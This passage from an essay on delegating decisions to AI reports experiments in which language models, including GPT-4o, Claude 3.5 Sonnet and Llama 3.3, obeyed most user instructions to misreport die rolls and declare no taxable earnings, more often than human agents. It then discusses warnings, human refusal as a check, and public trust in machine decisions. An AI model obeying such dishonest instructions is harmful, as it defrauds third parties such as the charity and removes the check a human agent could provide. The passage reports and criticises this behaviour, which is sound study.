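In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people were not clearly more likely to ask this of the model. But the models were more likely than the humans to obey. Three of the four models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out 98 per cent of the instructions that asked for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79 per cent. Many of the human agents reported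 the rolls honestly, although they would have earned more by obeying.

A fourth study used a tax return instead of a die. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare their earnings, and 35 per cent of what they declared went to the Red Cross. The models obeyed about 60 per cent of the instructions to declare nothing. Across the die and tax tasks, people obeyed about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully.

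Warnings made the models less obedient, but a general reminder about honesty did little for most of them in the die task. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions, though a company can't easily write such a ban for every task. The stakes were tiny, and the percentages may no longer apply because newer models have replaced all four that were tested. Delegation can also make people behave better, as *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) found in a game about a shared danger.

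### What people accept and what is justified

These experiments support keeping a person in some decisions because a person may refuse, a reason that surveys of acceptance overlook. A clerk ordered to falsify a tax return can say no, and many people in the experiments did. If a company replaces the clerk with an obedient program, it removes that check, even if the manager who gives the orders stays.

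The form of instructions also matters. If an officer sets the medicine robot's goal as "fastest delivery", the robot may leave the Marine behind without her ordering it to. If she had to state what the robot should do about casualties, she would have to face the choice herself. The comparison with the experiments is imperfect, because the participants gained money by cheating, whereas the officer gains nothing from the Marine's death. Still, a vague goal can keep even an honest person from noticing that she is making a moral decision.

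A survey can measure whether people accept an arrangement, but not whether it is justified. In Bigman and Gray's surgery example, a doctor with a 75 per cent success rate would have 25 failures in 100 cases, and a computer with a 95 per cent rate would have five. If people prefer the doctor only because the computer can't feel, following their preference would mean 20 more failures. They might have better reasons, such as that the success rate leaves out what the family wants, or that someone should be answerable for a death. Those reasons have to be judged on their merits.

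People can also accept machine decisions when they shouldn't. The consumers in Nyilasy and colleagues' studies trusted AI to enforce rules because it had no motives of its own. But in Köbis and colleagues' experiments, such programs readily followed instructions that served their users' motives. A company that wanted to overlook forced labour could tell its program to apply the rule loosely, and the public might trust the result more than a human inspector's report.

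Public opinion still matters to the decision, because patients may avoid a hospital whose methods they distrust, and people have a claim to be consulted about who decides their treatment or parole. A hospital that consults patients should also tell them how often the doctor and the machine succeed, since many of Bigman and Gray's participants chose differently once they could compare the two.
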